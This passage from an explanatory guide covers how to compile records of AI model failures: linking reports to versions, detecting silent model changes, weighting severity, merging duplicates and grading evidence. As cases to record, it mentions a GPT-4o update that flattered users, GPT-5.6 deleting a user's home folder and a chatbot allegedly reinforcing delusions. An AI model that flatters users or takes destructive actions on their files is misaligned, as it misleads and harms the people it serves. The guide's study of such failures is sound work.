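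The separate grades matter for cases like the API complaint of 2 April. A request log containing the name claude-opus-4-6 would confirm the snapshot, because that name always refers to the same one, but the cause would still be unknown.

### When two versions remain possible

Suppose a developer is gradually releasing a new version. The old version handles 90% of requests and the new one 10%. A user reports a failure, but the report doesn't show which version failed.

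If the old version fails once per million requests and the new one five times, 10 million requests should produce nine failures from the old version and five from the new. The report then has a 9 in 14 chance, or 64%, of concerning the old version and a 36% chance of concerning the new one. This assumes that users are equally likely to report either version's failures. The general formula is:

probability that a version was responsible = its traffic share × its failure rate ÷ the sum of the same product for every candidate

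Neither version reaches 80%, so the link is unknown.

The calculation requires the failure rates, which the compiler is trying to measure. Suppose there are 14 unlabelled reports from those 10 million requests, and the compiler assumes that both versions fail at the same rate. Dividing the reports in proportion to traffic assigns 12.6 to the old version and 1.4 to the new one. Both then appear to fail 1.4 times per million requests, which seems to confirm the assumption. If the compiler had assumed that the new version failed five times as often, the same reports would have seemed to confirm that instead, because they show only the total for both versions.

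Assigning every report to the more likely version is even worse. The old version would get all 14 failures and the new one would get none, even though the new one is five times less reliable.

Resolving this circularity requires other evidence. If logs identify the version in a representative sample of failures, researchers can estimate the rates from that sample. A change in each version's share of traffic can also help. In this example, the two versions together fail 1.4 times per million requests when the new one has 10% of traffic. If its share rises to 50%, the combined rate rises to 3. Solving the two resulting equations gives one failure per million requests for the old version and five for the new. This method needs many more than 14 reports, and it works only if users' requests and reporting habits stay much the same during the rollout. It also requires traffic shares, which developers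 seldom publish.

When no evidence shows which of two versions produced certain failures, researchers can run the comparison twice, assigning all of those failures first to one version and then to the other. If the same version looks worse both times, the missing information doesn't affect the ranking.

### What should reports contain?

Much of this work would be unnecessary if reports identified the configuration. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that they include the exact model and system version, along with settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. It also recommends that developers keep change logs and activity logs for investigators. The change logs would list updates to each model version and the software around it, and the activity logs would record the inputs and outputs of every component, with times and model identifiers.

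Activity logs may no longer exist by the time a complaint becomes public. When the paper appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Under agreements with some customers, it normally stored nothing.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location, which can affect what laws apply. But most of the forms in the FLARE-AI survey ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. On a form with only a model name and a date, the two complaints of 2 April would look the same, although one overlaps two known faults and the other overlaps none.

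If the version field were compulsory, many people would guess. A form could instead ask for the product, the time of the failure and any settings the user had changed. A compiler with a good change log could often work out the version from those details.

### Can outsiders detect a silent change?

Developers don't announce every change, and researchers have tried to detect changes from outside. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Chauvin and colleagues point out that this took thousands of queries and that the versions were explicitly different. The comparison could show that behaviour changed between versions, but it didn't test whether a supposedly fixed version stayed the same.

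Newer methods of detecting model changes are cheap enough to run every hour. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, so the researchers compare averages from two periods. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for an earlier method.

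The team monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint would have about a 35% chance of changing at least once during a six-month observation window. But 34 of the 37 suspected changes were in models with downloadable weights, and the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none, so the average is a poor guide to any particular provider.

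The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. When the researchers asked providers about some of the earlier changes, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the probabilities the method requires.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids that last problem by using only the model's ordinary output. Its method relies on prompts where two first tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the likeliest token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time, but a tied prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and then one of the two tokens stops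 appearing.

Using only one tied prompt would cause many false alarms. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will produce the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. The team therefore used five prompts for nearly every endpoint, sampled each three times a day, and counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days.

Monitoring of 53 endpoints over 23 days detected eight changes. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of these in its changelog. On 29 January it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Anyone who identified the model by the name in the request would have attributed the new model's failures to the old one.

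A compiler can use these tests to date the start of a new configuration, but only if someone was already monitoring the endpoint. The tests don't show whether the change made the model better or worse.

They are also harder to run on some of the newest models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra doesn't return token probabilities or let users set the temperature. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its API in October 2026, and models from Claude 4.7 onwards had already rejected any value except the default. Repeated benchmark tests need neither feature, but they cost more. One such project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

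## How should failures be weighted by severity?

After matching a failure to a model version, the compiler has to judge how severe it was. If every failure counted the same, a stray Chinese character in an English answer would count as much as a deleted home folder. Anyone who adds up the failures also has to decide how many small ones equal a large one. People with the same evidence often disagree about both judgments.

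### What does one grade mix together?

A failure can be called "severe" because it hurt someone badly, affected many people, did damage that can't be undone, lasted a long time or is likely to recur. A failure can rate high on one of these measures and low on another, as two of OpenAI's failures show.

| Dimension | Flattering GPT-4o update, 2025 | GPT-5.6 deleting files, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of harm | Slight for most users, possibly serious for someone in crisis | Loss of the user's home folder |
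| People affected | Unknown share of 500 million weekly users | A handful of cases |
| Reversibility | OpenAI restored an earlier version, but users may have acted on bad advice | Probably only with a backup |
| Duration | About five days | Moments, though the loss may be permanent |
| Likelihood of recurrence | Lower after the rollback | Lower in Codex, unknown in other software |

Someone who cares most about depth will grade the deletions as more severe, while someone who cares most about reach may give the flattery the higher grade. Recording depth and reach in separate fields lets readers see which judgement the compiler made.

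The EU's rules on technology failures at financial firms set separate thresholds for the number of clients affected (100,000, or 10% of users), duration (24 hours), financial impact (€100,000) and the number of member states involved, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own framework for AI incidents also assesses irreversibility separately. For example, a user can change a leaked password but can't make a leaked medical history private again.

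The severity weight should not include how likely a failure is to recur. Each recurrence adds a row, so giving the original row extra weight would count the repeats twice. Weighting by the number of people affected also double-counts if the compiler has already made a row for each person.

### Harm that happened and harm that nearly happened

An early scheme from CSET, the Georgetown research center, graded incidents from negligible to critical. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, "moderate" covered both injuries and near injuries. A separate field distinguished the two, but annotators marked it unclear for 44 of 100 incidents.

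CSET's later framework separates actual from potential harm. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that misses a red light because of the angle of the sun. If the car hits a pedestrian, harm has occurred. If the pedestrian jumps clear, the event is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, the event shows only that harm could plausibly occur later. The car makes the same mistake in all three cases, so a grade based on actual harm depends partly on luck. Grading by potential harm instead requires the grader to guess what might have happened.

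A failure's grades for actual and potential harm can differ widely. Gomez and colleagues describe how security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. On a five-level scale, the harm that occurred scored 2 or 3, but attackers could have raised it to 4 or 5 by exploiting the exposure.

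The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) classifies actual harm as an incident, a serious incident or a disaster, and potential harm as a hazard or a serious hazard. A failure record should likewise have separate fields for actual and potential harm. The main outcome label should use actual harm, which requires less guesswork. The total for potential harm should appear beside it, because a model with little actual harm but much potential harm may have been lucky.

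### Harm to individuals and to society

Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted said severity assessments must distinguish effects on individuals from effects on society. One reason is that small harms can add up. Gomez and colleagues cite the nonconsensual sexualized images that people made with Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity.

The paper gives conflicting grades for the images as a whole. In one passage they reach 4 or 5 together, but in another they don't reach 4 in any single category, because the scale's descriptions don't fit distress or loss of dignity. They score 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining those scores. The overall grade therefore depends on whether the grader adds up the cases, the categories or neither.

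Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in such a rate instead of waiting for a single incident. A compiler should put the estimate in a separate note, with the model version and date if OpenAI provides them. It shouldn't count as 500,000 failures, because it doesn't show that the model caused or worsened anyone's condition.

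### How do existing scales set a grade?

Software security uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, such as how an attacker would reach the flaw and how much it would affect confidentiality, and a formula turns the answers into a score. The main questions concern damage to computer systems and their data, so CVSS works for a leak of customer data but is a poor fit for a chatbot that encourages a delusion.

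OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has adapted CVSS for AI agents in a scale called AIVSS. The grader starts with the CVSS score and rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy and memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1. The formula is:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

Suppose a flaw scores 6.0 on CVSS, the features add up to 5, and someone has shown that an attack works, which sets the threat multiplier at 0.97. Without safeguards, the mitigation factor is 1 and the score rises to 7.9, moving the flaw from medium to high. Strong safeguards lower the factor to 0.67 and the score to 5.3. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional, so a later edition could change the grade even if the flaw stayed the same.

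OWASP also warns against averaging the scores. The scores rank flaws, but the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. Adding the scores has the same problem, because two flaws scored 5 would count the same as one scored 10.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker grades harm instead of flaws. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and uses 13 categories of harm with five levels each, from negligible to catastrophic. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the tracker's language model lists the harms in response to one request and grades them in response to another. The second request omits the reports' commentary, which had contributed to errors.

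Mylius doesn't claim that a given level is equally severe in every category, so level 3 for financial loss may not be as bad as level 3 for physical harm. Anyone adding up these grades might therefore need 65 weights, one for each combination of category and level. A "negligible" grade should also be interpreted carefully, because the tracker uses it when the reports mention no harm of that type.

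Laws also imply severity grades. SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophic risk are 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If we treat these as equivalent, each casualty corresponds to about $20 million in damage. The thresholds in the earlier version of New York's RAISE Act imply $10 million per casualty. Legislators may not have intended these exchange rates, but a compiler who borrowed the thresholds would adopt them and would also weight deaths and serious injuries equally.

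The thresholds also can't rank failures that fall below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. Both this breach and a wrong refund policy would fall below California's two thresholds, which therefore wouldn't distinguish between them. Legal reporting deadlines are no substitute, since they partly reflect how urgently officials need to act.

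### How well do graders agree?

Even experienced graders aren't very consistent. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS and later asked 59 of them to rate the same vulnerabilities again. Of those 59, 68% gave different severity ratings the second time.

Missing facts can explain some of the disagreement. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of language models that grade bug bounty reports, describes a report that didn't say who could call the vulnerable function. The official grade and some of the models' grades rested on opposite assumptions about this. In the study's worked example, reading one question differently moved the score by up to 1.4 points, which can be enough to change the severity level.

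MIT asked two experts to grade ten AI incidents for ten types of harm. Their weighted kappa was 0.31, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Several language models met the undemanding standard of agreeing with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other.

Raters in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) did much better. Eight people used AIVSS to assess threats to a payment system for AI agents, and pairs of raters arrived at the same severity band 92.3% of the time. They had practised on two examples and answered specific questions instead of choosing a band themselves, which may have helped. But the figure isn't corrected for chance, and agreement would be high if most threats belonged in the same band.

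| Scale | Who graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 59 users, repeating earlier ratings | 68% gave different ratings |
| AIVSS | Eight raters with practice examples | 92.3% agreement between pairs |
| MIT harm scale | Two experts, ten incidents | Weighted kappa of 0.31 |
| MIT harm scale, automated | Language model, with human spot-checks | About 20% of incidents may be off by one or two levels |

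Intangible harm is especially difficult to grade. Hoffmann and Frase describe an automated camera at a Scottish football match that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, and others would say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. A written rule with examples can make graders more consistent, but it can't show which view is right.

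At least two people should grade each serious failure without seeing each other's grades. The record should keep the original grades as well as the agreed one, because a failure that one careful person graded "minor" and another graded "severe" is a good candidate for a sensitivity check.

### A closer look at a 50-incident dataset

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) presents a dataset that combines severity with time to detection. The abstract describes the dataset as 50 real-world incidents from public sources, but according to the methods section, only 36 are public cases. The other 14 are synthetic composites based on anonymized company failures.

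Bajaj assigned the severity grades alone. An outside engineer, whose research the paper cites, checked the class of failure for 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all of them. Nobody checked the severity grades, and the paper's table lists "critical", "high", "medium" and "low" without defining them.

The severity figures are also mislabelled. The paper says they cover only public cases, but three of the five percentages are impossible with that number of cases. They match the totals when synthetic cases are included.

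| Class of failure | Public cases | Synthetic cases | Share graded critical or high | Count that fits | Median hours to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 0 | 92% | 12 of 13 | 72 |
| Integration | 10 | 3 | 85% | 11 of 13 | 48 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 3 | 71% | 5 of 7 | 2 |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 | 67% | 4 of 6 | 120 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 0 | 60% | 3 of 5 | 720 |

A sixth class, operational failures, consists entirely of synthetic cases. The share of all cases graded critical or high is 81% in the paper's table and 83% in its text. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for AI failures in general, because Bajaj drew heavily on court cases and regulatory filings, which rarely concern minor faults.

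The dataset also covers systems other than language models. Its sources include the inquiry into Horizon, the Post Office accounting system that led to wrongful prosecutions in the UK, and it includes a Waymo driving error. A compiler can't merge two sources' "critical" failures just because the labels match. Bajaj grades a lawyer's use of invented ChatGPT citations as critical, while CSET's early scale reserved that grade for many deaths or near-deaths, or serious disruption at a national or global scale.

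The idea of considering detection times is more useful than the estimates themselves. A fault that goes unnoticed for 720 hours can reach many more people than one that engineers catch in two. The compiler should record the delay separately, though, because it depends on the quality of the monitoring as well as the fault.

### Adding up the failures

A weighted total turns the grades into one number:

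weighted total = sum, over all failures, of severity weight × attribution confidence

Attribution confidence is the probability that this model version was responsible for the failure. A severe failure with a weight of 15 and an attribution confidence of 80% adds 12 to the total.

Suppose two models have had equal use, and each failure is linked to a model version with certainty. Model A has 40 minor failures and 1 severe one, while Model B has 10 minor failures and 3 severe ones. Each minor failure counts as 1.

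| Weight of a severe failure | Model A | Model B | Worse record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43 | 19 | A |
| 15 | 55 | 55 | Tie |
| 30 | 70 | 100 | B |

Suppose model A has 30 more minor failures than model B, and B has two more severe ones. A looks worse if a severe failure counts as fewer than 15 minor ones, and B looks worse if it counts as more. The right weight can't be determined from the record alone, because choosing it is a value judgement. A marketing firm and a hospital could reasonably choose different weights.

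Published weights involve the same judgement. Bajaj counts a critical failure as 3, a high one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The most serious failure counts only six times as much as the least serious, and A would look worse whichever two of these grades were compared. Bajaj uses the weights to set a limit on failures per 1,000 requests, but the paper's main example contains an arithmetic error. Two failures in 100,000 credit decisions use up 5% of the limit, not 50% as printed.

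Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that a shared scale treats very different harms as comparable. They add that deaths and property damage fit numerical thresholds more easily than diffuse or cumulative harm, so the choice of scale affects whose injuries get attention.

### What can researchers do about the weights?

The simplest remedy is to publish the number of failures at each severity grade, so that readers who reject the weighted total can apply their own weights. But a back-test across many models usually needs one outcome per model, which a table of counts doesn't provide.

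Researchers who need a single number should fix the weights before they see the failures, just as they fix the benchmark scores in a back-test. This stops them from picking weights that suit a favoured benchmark, but it doesn't make the weights correct.

The third remedy is to report the range of weights under which a ranking holds. In the example, B has the worse record if one severe failure is worse than 15 minor ones. Readers can decide whether they think that condition is true without redoing the calculation.

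Sometimes one model has a lower weighted total than another under every reasonable choice of weights. This is true for any weights that rise with severity if the model has fewer failures at the worst grade, fewer at the two worst grades combined, and so on down the scale. Neither A nor B passes this test, because A has fewer severe failures (1 against 3) but more failures overall (41 against 13). *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that also relies on the order of severity grades and doesn't need precise numerical estimates of harm.

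The range should also allow for mistakes in grading and doubts about attribution. If one of B's severe failures was really minor, the tipping point rises from 15 to 29. If A's only severe failure was really minor, it falls to about 10. If two of B's severe failures are each attributed to it with only 80% confidence, the tipping point is 18.75.

It makes sense to use all three remedies by reporting the counts first, then one total based on weights fixed in advance, with the range beside it. If regrading a single failure reverses the ranking, the researcher should call the result a tie.

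### Should one catastrophe decide the result?

A common objection to weighted totals is that one catastrophe can make years of careful records of minor failures almost irrelevant to the comparison. If a catastrophe counts as 1,000 and a minor failure as 1, a model with one catastrophe and no other failures has five times the total of a model with 200 minor failures.

In a record of consequences, a failure that killed many people should far outweigh 200 awkward answers from another model. Reducing its weight to make the totals look less lopsided would misstate how much harm occurred.

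Severity-weighted totals can be a poor guide to what a model will do next, because one event is weak evidence of a rate. If two models each have a 5% chance of a catastrophe during the observation window, there is a 9.5% chance that exactly one of them will have one. The totals would then show a huge difference between equally risky models.

Researchers can account for a single catastrophe's large effect on a model's total without changing the weight. They can report the total with and without the catastrophe, and in a back-test they can compare the models' ranks instead of their totals. The model with the catastrophe would still rank last, but its score couldn't determine the whole correlation. Investigating the cause would also help, because a fault that remains in the model is a better reason to expect another catastrophe than the size of the first one.

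## How are the sources merged into one record?

Severity weights only make sense if each failure appears in the record once. The same failure can turn up in a postmortem, a database entry, a lawsuit and a dozen forum posts, often under different names and dates. The compiler has to merge these reports into one entry without also merging reports of different failures that look alike.

### The order of work

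As with the severity weights, most of the decisions come before anyone sees the failures.

1. **Choose the models and the observation window.** Include every model in the group, such as all those that the largest developers released in one year, whether or not anyone has complained about them. A list of models with famous failures would leave out the quiet ones that a back-test needs. Every version gets a window of the same length.
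2. **Write the coding rules.** They define a failure, the unit of counting, the severity grades and the evidence needed to link a failure to a version. Try them on a few cases from models outside the group, then fix them.
3. **Search every source with the same effort for each model.** Use the same databases, kinds of search term and number of hours, and log the searches that found nothing. Atherton and McGregor tell editors looking for existing records to try system names, alternate spellings, case names, locations and distinctive phrases.
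4. **Merge duplicates.** Keep a link to every source, and keep the old identifiers so that other researchers can trace what happened to an entry.
5. **Code version and severity.** Two people do this separately, working from the original sources.
6. **Freeze the dataset.** Save a dated, numbered copy before anyone compares it with the benchmark scores.
7. **Log later corrections.** Record the old value, the new value, the date and the reason. Researchers can then report the back-test for both the frozen copy and the corrected one.

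The coders should not see the models' benchmark scores, because their labels will be used to test whether those scores predict failures. A coder who knows that a model came last on a safety benchmark may be quicker to believe a vague complaint about that model. The benchmark would then appear to have predicted a failure that was recorded partly because of the model's score.

Coders are hard to blind completely because a model's name reveals its reputation. One person can link failures to versions, and another can grade severity from summaries with the names removed. If language models are used as coders, their training data may include the scores, and some would be grading their own developer's products. Using models from several developers would help with that conflict of interest.

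In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor as they stood in early September 2026. They wrote their codebook before they started coding and screened the OECD's entries for actual harm. The merged set contained 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from the OECD's monitor. The monitor's own list was almost twice as long as the merged set, so adding up the three databases would have given a far larger total.

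The team wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about these risks, so the labels cover the company and the type of harm but not the model version. The coders also didn't copy the databases' labels. In one incident, the AI Incident Database lists the hackers who exploited a Meta system as deployers alongside Meta. A compiler who copied that field would wrongly record the hackers as running the system.

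### What counts as one?

One defect can produce thousands of bad answers, hundreds of complaints, ten news articles and one postmortem. Whether that adds up to one failure or thousands depends on the unit:

- An **occurrence** is a single instance of the failure, such as one bad answer.
- A **report** is one document or complaint that describes it.
- An **incident** is a bounded event or episode, which may contain many occurrences and attract many reports.
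- A **failure mode** is a kind of failure that can recur, defined by what would prevent it.

Suppose Model A has one defect, which causes 5,000 bad answers, 300 complaints, ten articles and a postmortem. Model B has four separate incidents, three of them caused by the same recurring fault. Each incident produces 15 bad answers, two complaints and one article.

| Unit | Model A | Model B | Worse record |
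|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 5,000 | 60 | A |
| Reports | 311 | 12 | A |
| Incidents | 1 | 4 | B |
| Failure modes | 1 | 2 | B |

In real data too, the count depends heavily on the unit. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in March 2026, about four per incident. Occurrences are harder to count. Paeth and colleagues point out that when a chatbot has millions of users, even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people, and nobody outside the developer is likely to know how many.

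Reports mostly measure attention, so the incident is the most practical unit for a public record, with occurrences and reports in their own fields.

A workable rule is that one incident is one continuous episode in one model version with one established cause. If the developer fixes the fault and it returns, that is a second incident of the same failure mode. If nobody has established a cause, each affected person or organization gets a separate row. Other rules are defensible, but compilers have to apply the same one to every model. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of AI agent failures, also defines its unit of counting and avoids claims about how common the failures are.

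The compiler can't rely on the databases' own counts and has to merge some entries and split others before counting. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the OECD's monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a story that journalists return to months later can become several entries. The AI Incident Database sometimes gives several closely related events a single number.

### Matching reports by text

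Software can help find duplicates. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it could match a new report to an incident already in the AI Incident Database, using an October 2024 copy with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. A small language model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then ranks the existing incidents by how closely their lists resemble the new report's.

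The best of the seven methods, which used the model multi-qa-MiniLM-L6-cos-v1, put the right incident among its top three suggestions for 98.2% of the test reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard keyword search. The best method's rate fell to 77.2% when it had only titles, so compilers should save the full text of their sources. Russo and colleagues don't report how often the first suggestion was right, but their other figures imply about 95%.

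A compiler's task is harder than this test. Every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the program never had to recognize a new event. It always produces a ranked list, even if nothing on the list fits. Editors also write an incident's description from its reports, so some descriptions probably contained details from the report the program was trying to match. In a separate experiment with about the same amount of training data, the top-three figure was 95.3%.

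Comparing the wording of two reports can give the wrong answer about whether to merge them. Two lawsuits by different people who say a chatbot encouraged their delusions may read almost alike, so the program might suggest merging them. A customer's complaint and a company's technical postmortem may share few words even though they describe the same bug. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss causes that a report doesn't state.

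The software is therefore best used to suggest matches. A person should merge two reports only if the date, the product and the people or organizations involved are also consistent. If the evidence is unclear, the compiler can leave the rows separate, mark them as possible duplicates, and check whether merging them would change the ranking.

### Grouping incidents into failure modes

Deciding whether two incidents have the same failure mode requires a different test. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) assign two incidents to the same mode if one specific mechanism would detect or prevent both, and to different modes otherwise. The mechanism has to be something an engineer could build, so "be more careful" doesn't qualify.

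The team wanted to estimate how likely an AI system is to fail in a way that testers haven't yet seen. They used 4,961 recorded sessions in which people worked with coding agents. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found a failure in 738 of them, described the main one and proposed a way to prevent it. The number of modes then depended on how the team grouped the descriptions:

| Method | Failure modes |
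|---|---|
| Software groups descriptions with similar text | 538 |
| Software makes eight broad groups, then a language model applies the prevention test within each | 451 |
| Software groups similar text, with several failures allowed per session | 1,473 |

With 538 modes among 738 failed sessions, at least 338 modes must have appeared only once. Categories this narrow are of limited use for spotting recurring faults.

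The first method compares the wording of the failures and their proposed fixes, so it can separate two failures just because the language model described the same fix differently. The second can't merge matching failures that the software has already put in different broad groups. The third method's count is higher partly because it includes secondary failures, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the other two counts.

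Applying the prevention test also takes judgement. Anthropic's three serving bugs of 2025 had different causes, and fixing one would not have prevented the others. But continuous quality checks on the live system might have detected all three, and detection counts under the test as well as prevention, so the bugs could count as three modes or one. Li and colleagues tell their language model to prefer a concrete defect to the failure to detect it, which favours counting three.

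A failure mode is most useful as an extra label on each row, because researchers can then check whether a model's ten incidents are separate problems or one problem that its developer never fixed. Coding sessions come with a full transcript, but a news story about a chatbot may include almost nothing about the cause. If nobody can tell what would have prevented the failure, the failure mode should stay "unknown".

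### How strong is the evidence?

A merged record puts a developer's confession beside an untested claim in a lawsuit, so each row needs an evidence grade. Four grades cover most cases:

| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | The developer confirms the failure | The flattering GPT-4o update |
| Reproduced or established | Others reproduce it, or a court or regulator finds that it happened | The Air Canada refund error |
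| Reported | A news outlet describes it on the word of users or witnesses | The claim that Claude Code's brevity wording outlasted its announced removal |
| Alleged | Someone asserts it in a lawsuit that no court has decided | Michael Lines's account of GPT-4o |

The order is only a default. A lawsuit that includes complete chat logs can be better evidence than a news story with one anonymous source. Ten articles that quote the same company post count as one piece of evidence. A lawsuit's claims are still allegations when an article repeats them.

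Companies also rarely admit to incidents. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with securities filings from before and after the event, companies had reported fewer than 2% themselves, even though companies listed in the United States can face legal liability for misleading statements in those filings.

Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, give a useful example of evidence coding. They collected 37 public cases to inspire tests of AI agents that handle office tasks. Most of the cases are about people and organizations, such as Citibank's mistaken transfer to Revlon's lenders, so they don't belong in a record of AI failures. Zhao and Lin read a primary document for 25 cases. For three others, they read an official decision but relied on press reports for what happened, and for the remaining nine they had only press reports.

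Zhao and Lin's notes show why a record needs separate fields for the quality of a document and the status of a claim. They give a lawsuit against TD Bank the top source grade because they read a court document. But the case was at the motion-to-dismiss stage, when a court generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true without testing them, so they mark one detail of the case as alleged. They also flag six cases as marginal and give the total without them, 31, so readers can see how much depends on those six.

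Each claim should have its own evidence grade, because one row can contain several claims. OpenAI's admission establishes that its update flattered users, but not why it did. Dates should also be labeled by how certain they are. In the securities study, 865 of the 1,901 incidents had no known start date, and the team used the date in the database instead. Sidhu and colleagues describe a simple remedy, which is to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

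### When coders disagree

The share of cases on which two coders agree can be a very misleading measure of their consistency when a label is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 reports and each marks five as severe, but only two of those are the same reports. They agree on 94 of the 100 reports, but on only two of the eight that at least one of them marked as severe.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

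kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 90.5%, because two people who each marked five reports at random would usually both choose "not severe" for any given report. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.37. When severe cases are rare, a single label can change kappa substantially. If one coder also marked as severe a report that only the other had marked, kappa would rise to 0.52.

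*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same pattern in four studies where fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Coders agreed on more than 85% of cases, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also works when some labels are missing, was below 0.45. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) treats an alpha of at least 0.80 as reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative, and anything lower as unreliable.

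Automated coders need the same correction. In the coding-agent study, a cheaper model's judgments of whether each session had failed matched the reference labels 81.6% of the time. Only about 15% of the sessions had failed, so labeling every session a success would have matched about 85% of the time.

Language models can still code incidents well when the codebook is clear. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 code every incident and support each label with a quotation. On 100 incidents, its agreement with a human coder was 0.92 (kappa). Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a tenth of the incidents. Over three runs, kappa between the two models was 0.86 to 0.92 for who provided the AI system but 0.66 to 0.84 for who deployed it. The two models come from the same developer and may share mistakes, so the human check is important.

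The check should use cases that were not used to write the instructions. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a language model identified the work tasks involved in AI incidents. Its kappa with the researchers' agreed answers rose from 0.76 to 0.97 after they refined the prompt. Both values were measured on the same 100 incidents, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones.

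When coders disagree, they should explain their choices to each other before a third person decides. According to Paeth and colleagues, annotators using the GMF scheme save the relevant passage and their reasoning with each label, so that later reviewers can raise or lower the confidence assigned to it. If many disagreements concern the same rule, the rule is probably unclear. If coders rewrite it, they need to recode every earlier case it affects, for all the models.

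### A filled-in record

The record below merges some of the GPT-4o and Claude cases. The harm grades are illustrative, because actual grades would have to be assigned by two coders working independently. A full version would also include the source links, the standard each failure broke and how it became public.

| Model version | Failure | Dates | Occurrences | Actual harm | Origin of fault | Evidence | Link to version |
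|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 update | Flattering answers | 24 to 29 April 2025 | Unknown | Minor for most users; serious cases unknown | Training, probable | Admitted | Confirmed; snapshot identifier unknown |
| GPT-4o, version unknown | Reinforcing a user's delusions | Start unknown; overdose on 28 March 2025 | Unknown | Severe, alleged | Unknown | Alleged | Model probable; snapshot unknown |
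| Claude Sonnet 4 | Worse answers after requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 18 September 2025 | Unknown; 16% of requests in the worst hour | Minor | Configuration | Admitted | Confirmed |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Stray characters and faulty code | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Unknown | Minor | Configuration | Admitted | Confirmed |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Possible compiler fault | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Configuration, if it occurred | Developer could not reproduce it | Unknown |
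| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Compiler fault | Late August to 4 September 2025 | Unknown | Minor | Configuration | Admitted | Confirmed |

Sonnet 4 has two confirmed incidents and one possible one, all from a single postmortem. The dates alone show that the second GPT-4o row can't count against the April update. No row includes the number of occurrences, so the table can't provide a failure rate for any of these models.

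The possible compiler fault shows why the correction log matters. If someone had frozen this record on 10 September 2025, that row would have had the grade "admitted", because Anthropic still listed Sonnet 4 as affected. The frozen copy would keep that grade, and the log would show the later, lower one, with the date and reason for the change.

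## When can two models' records be compared?

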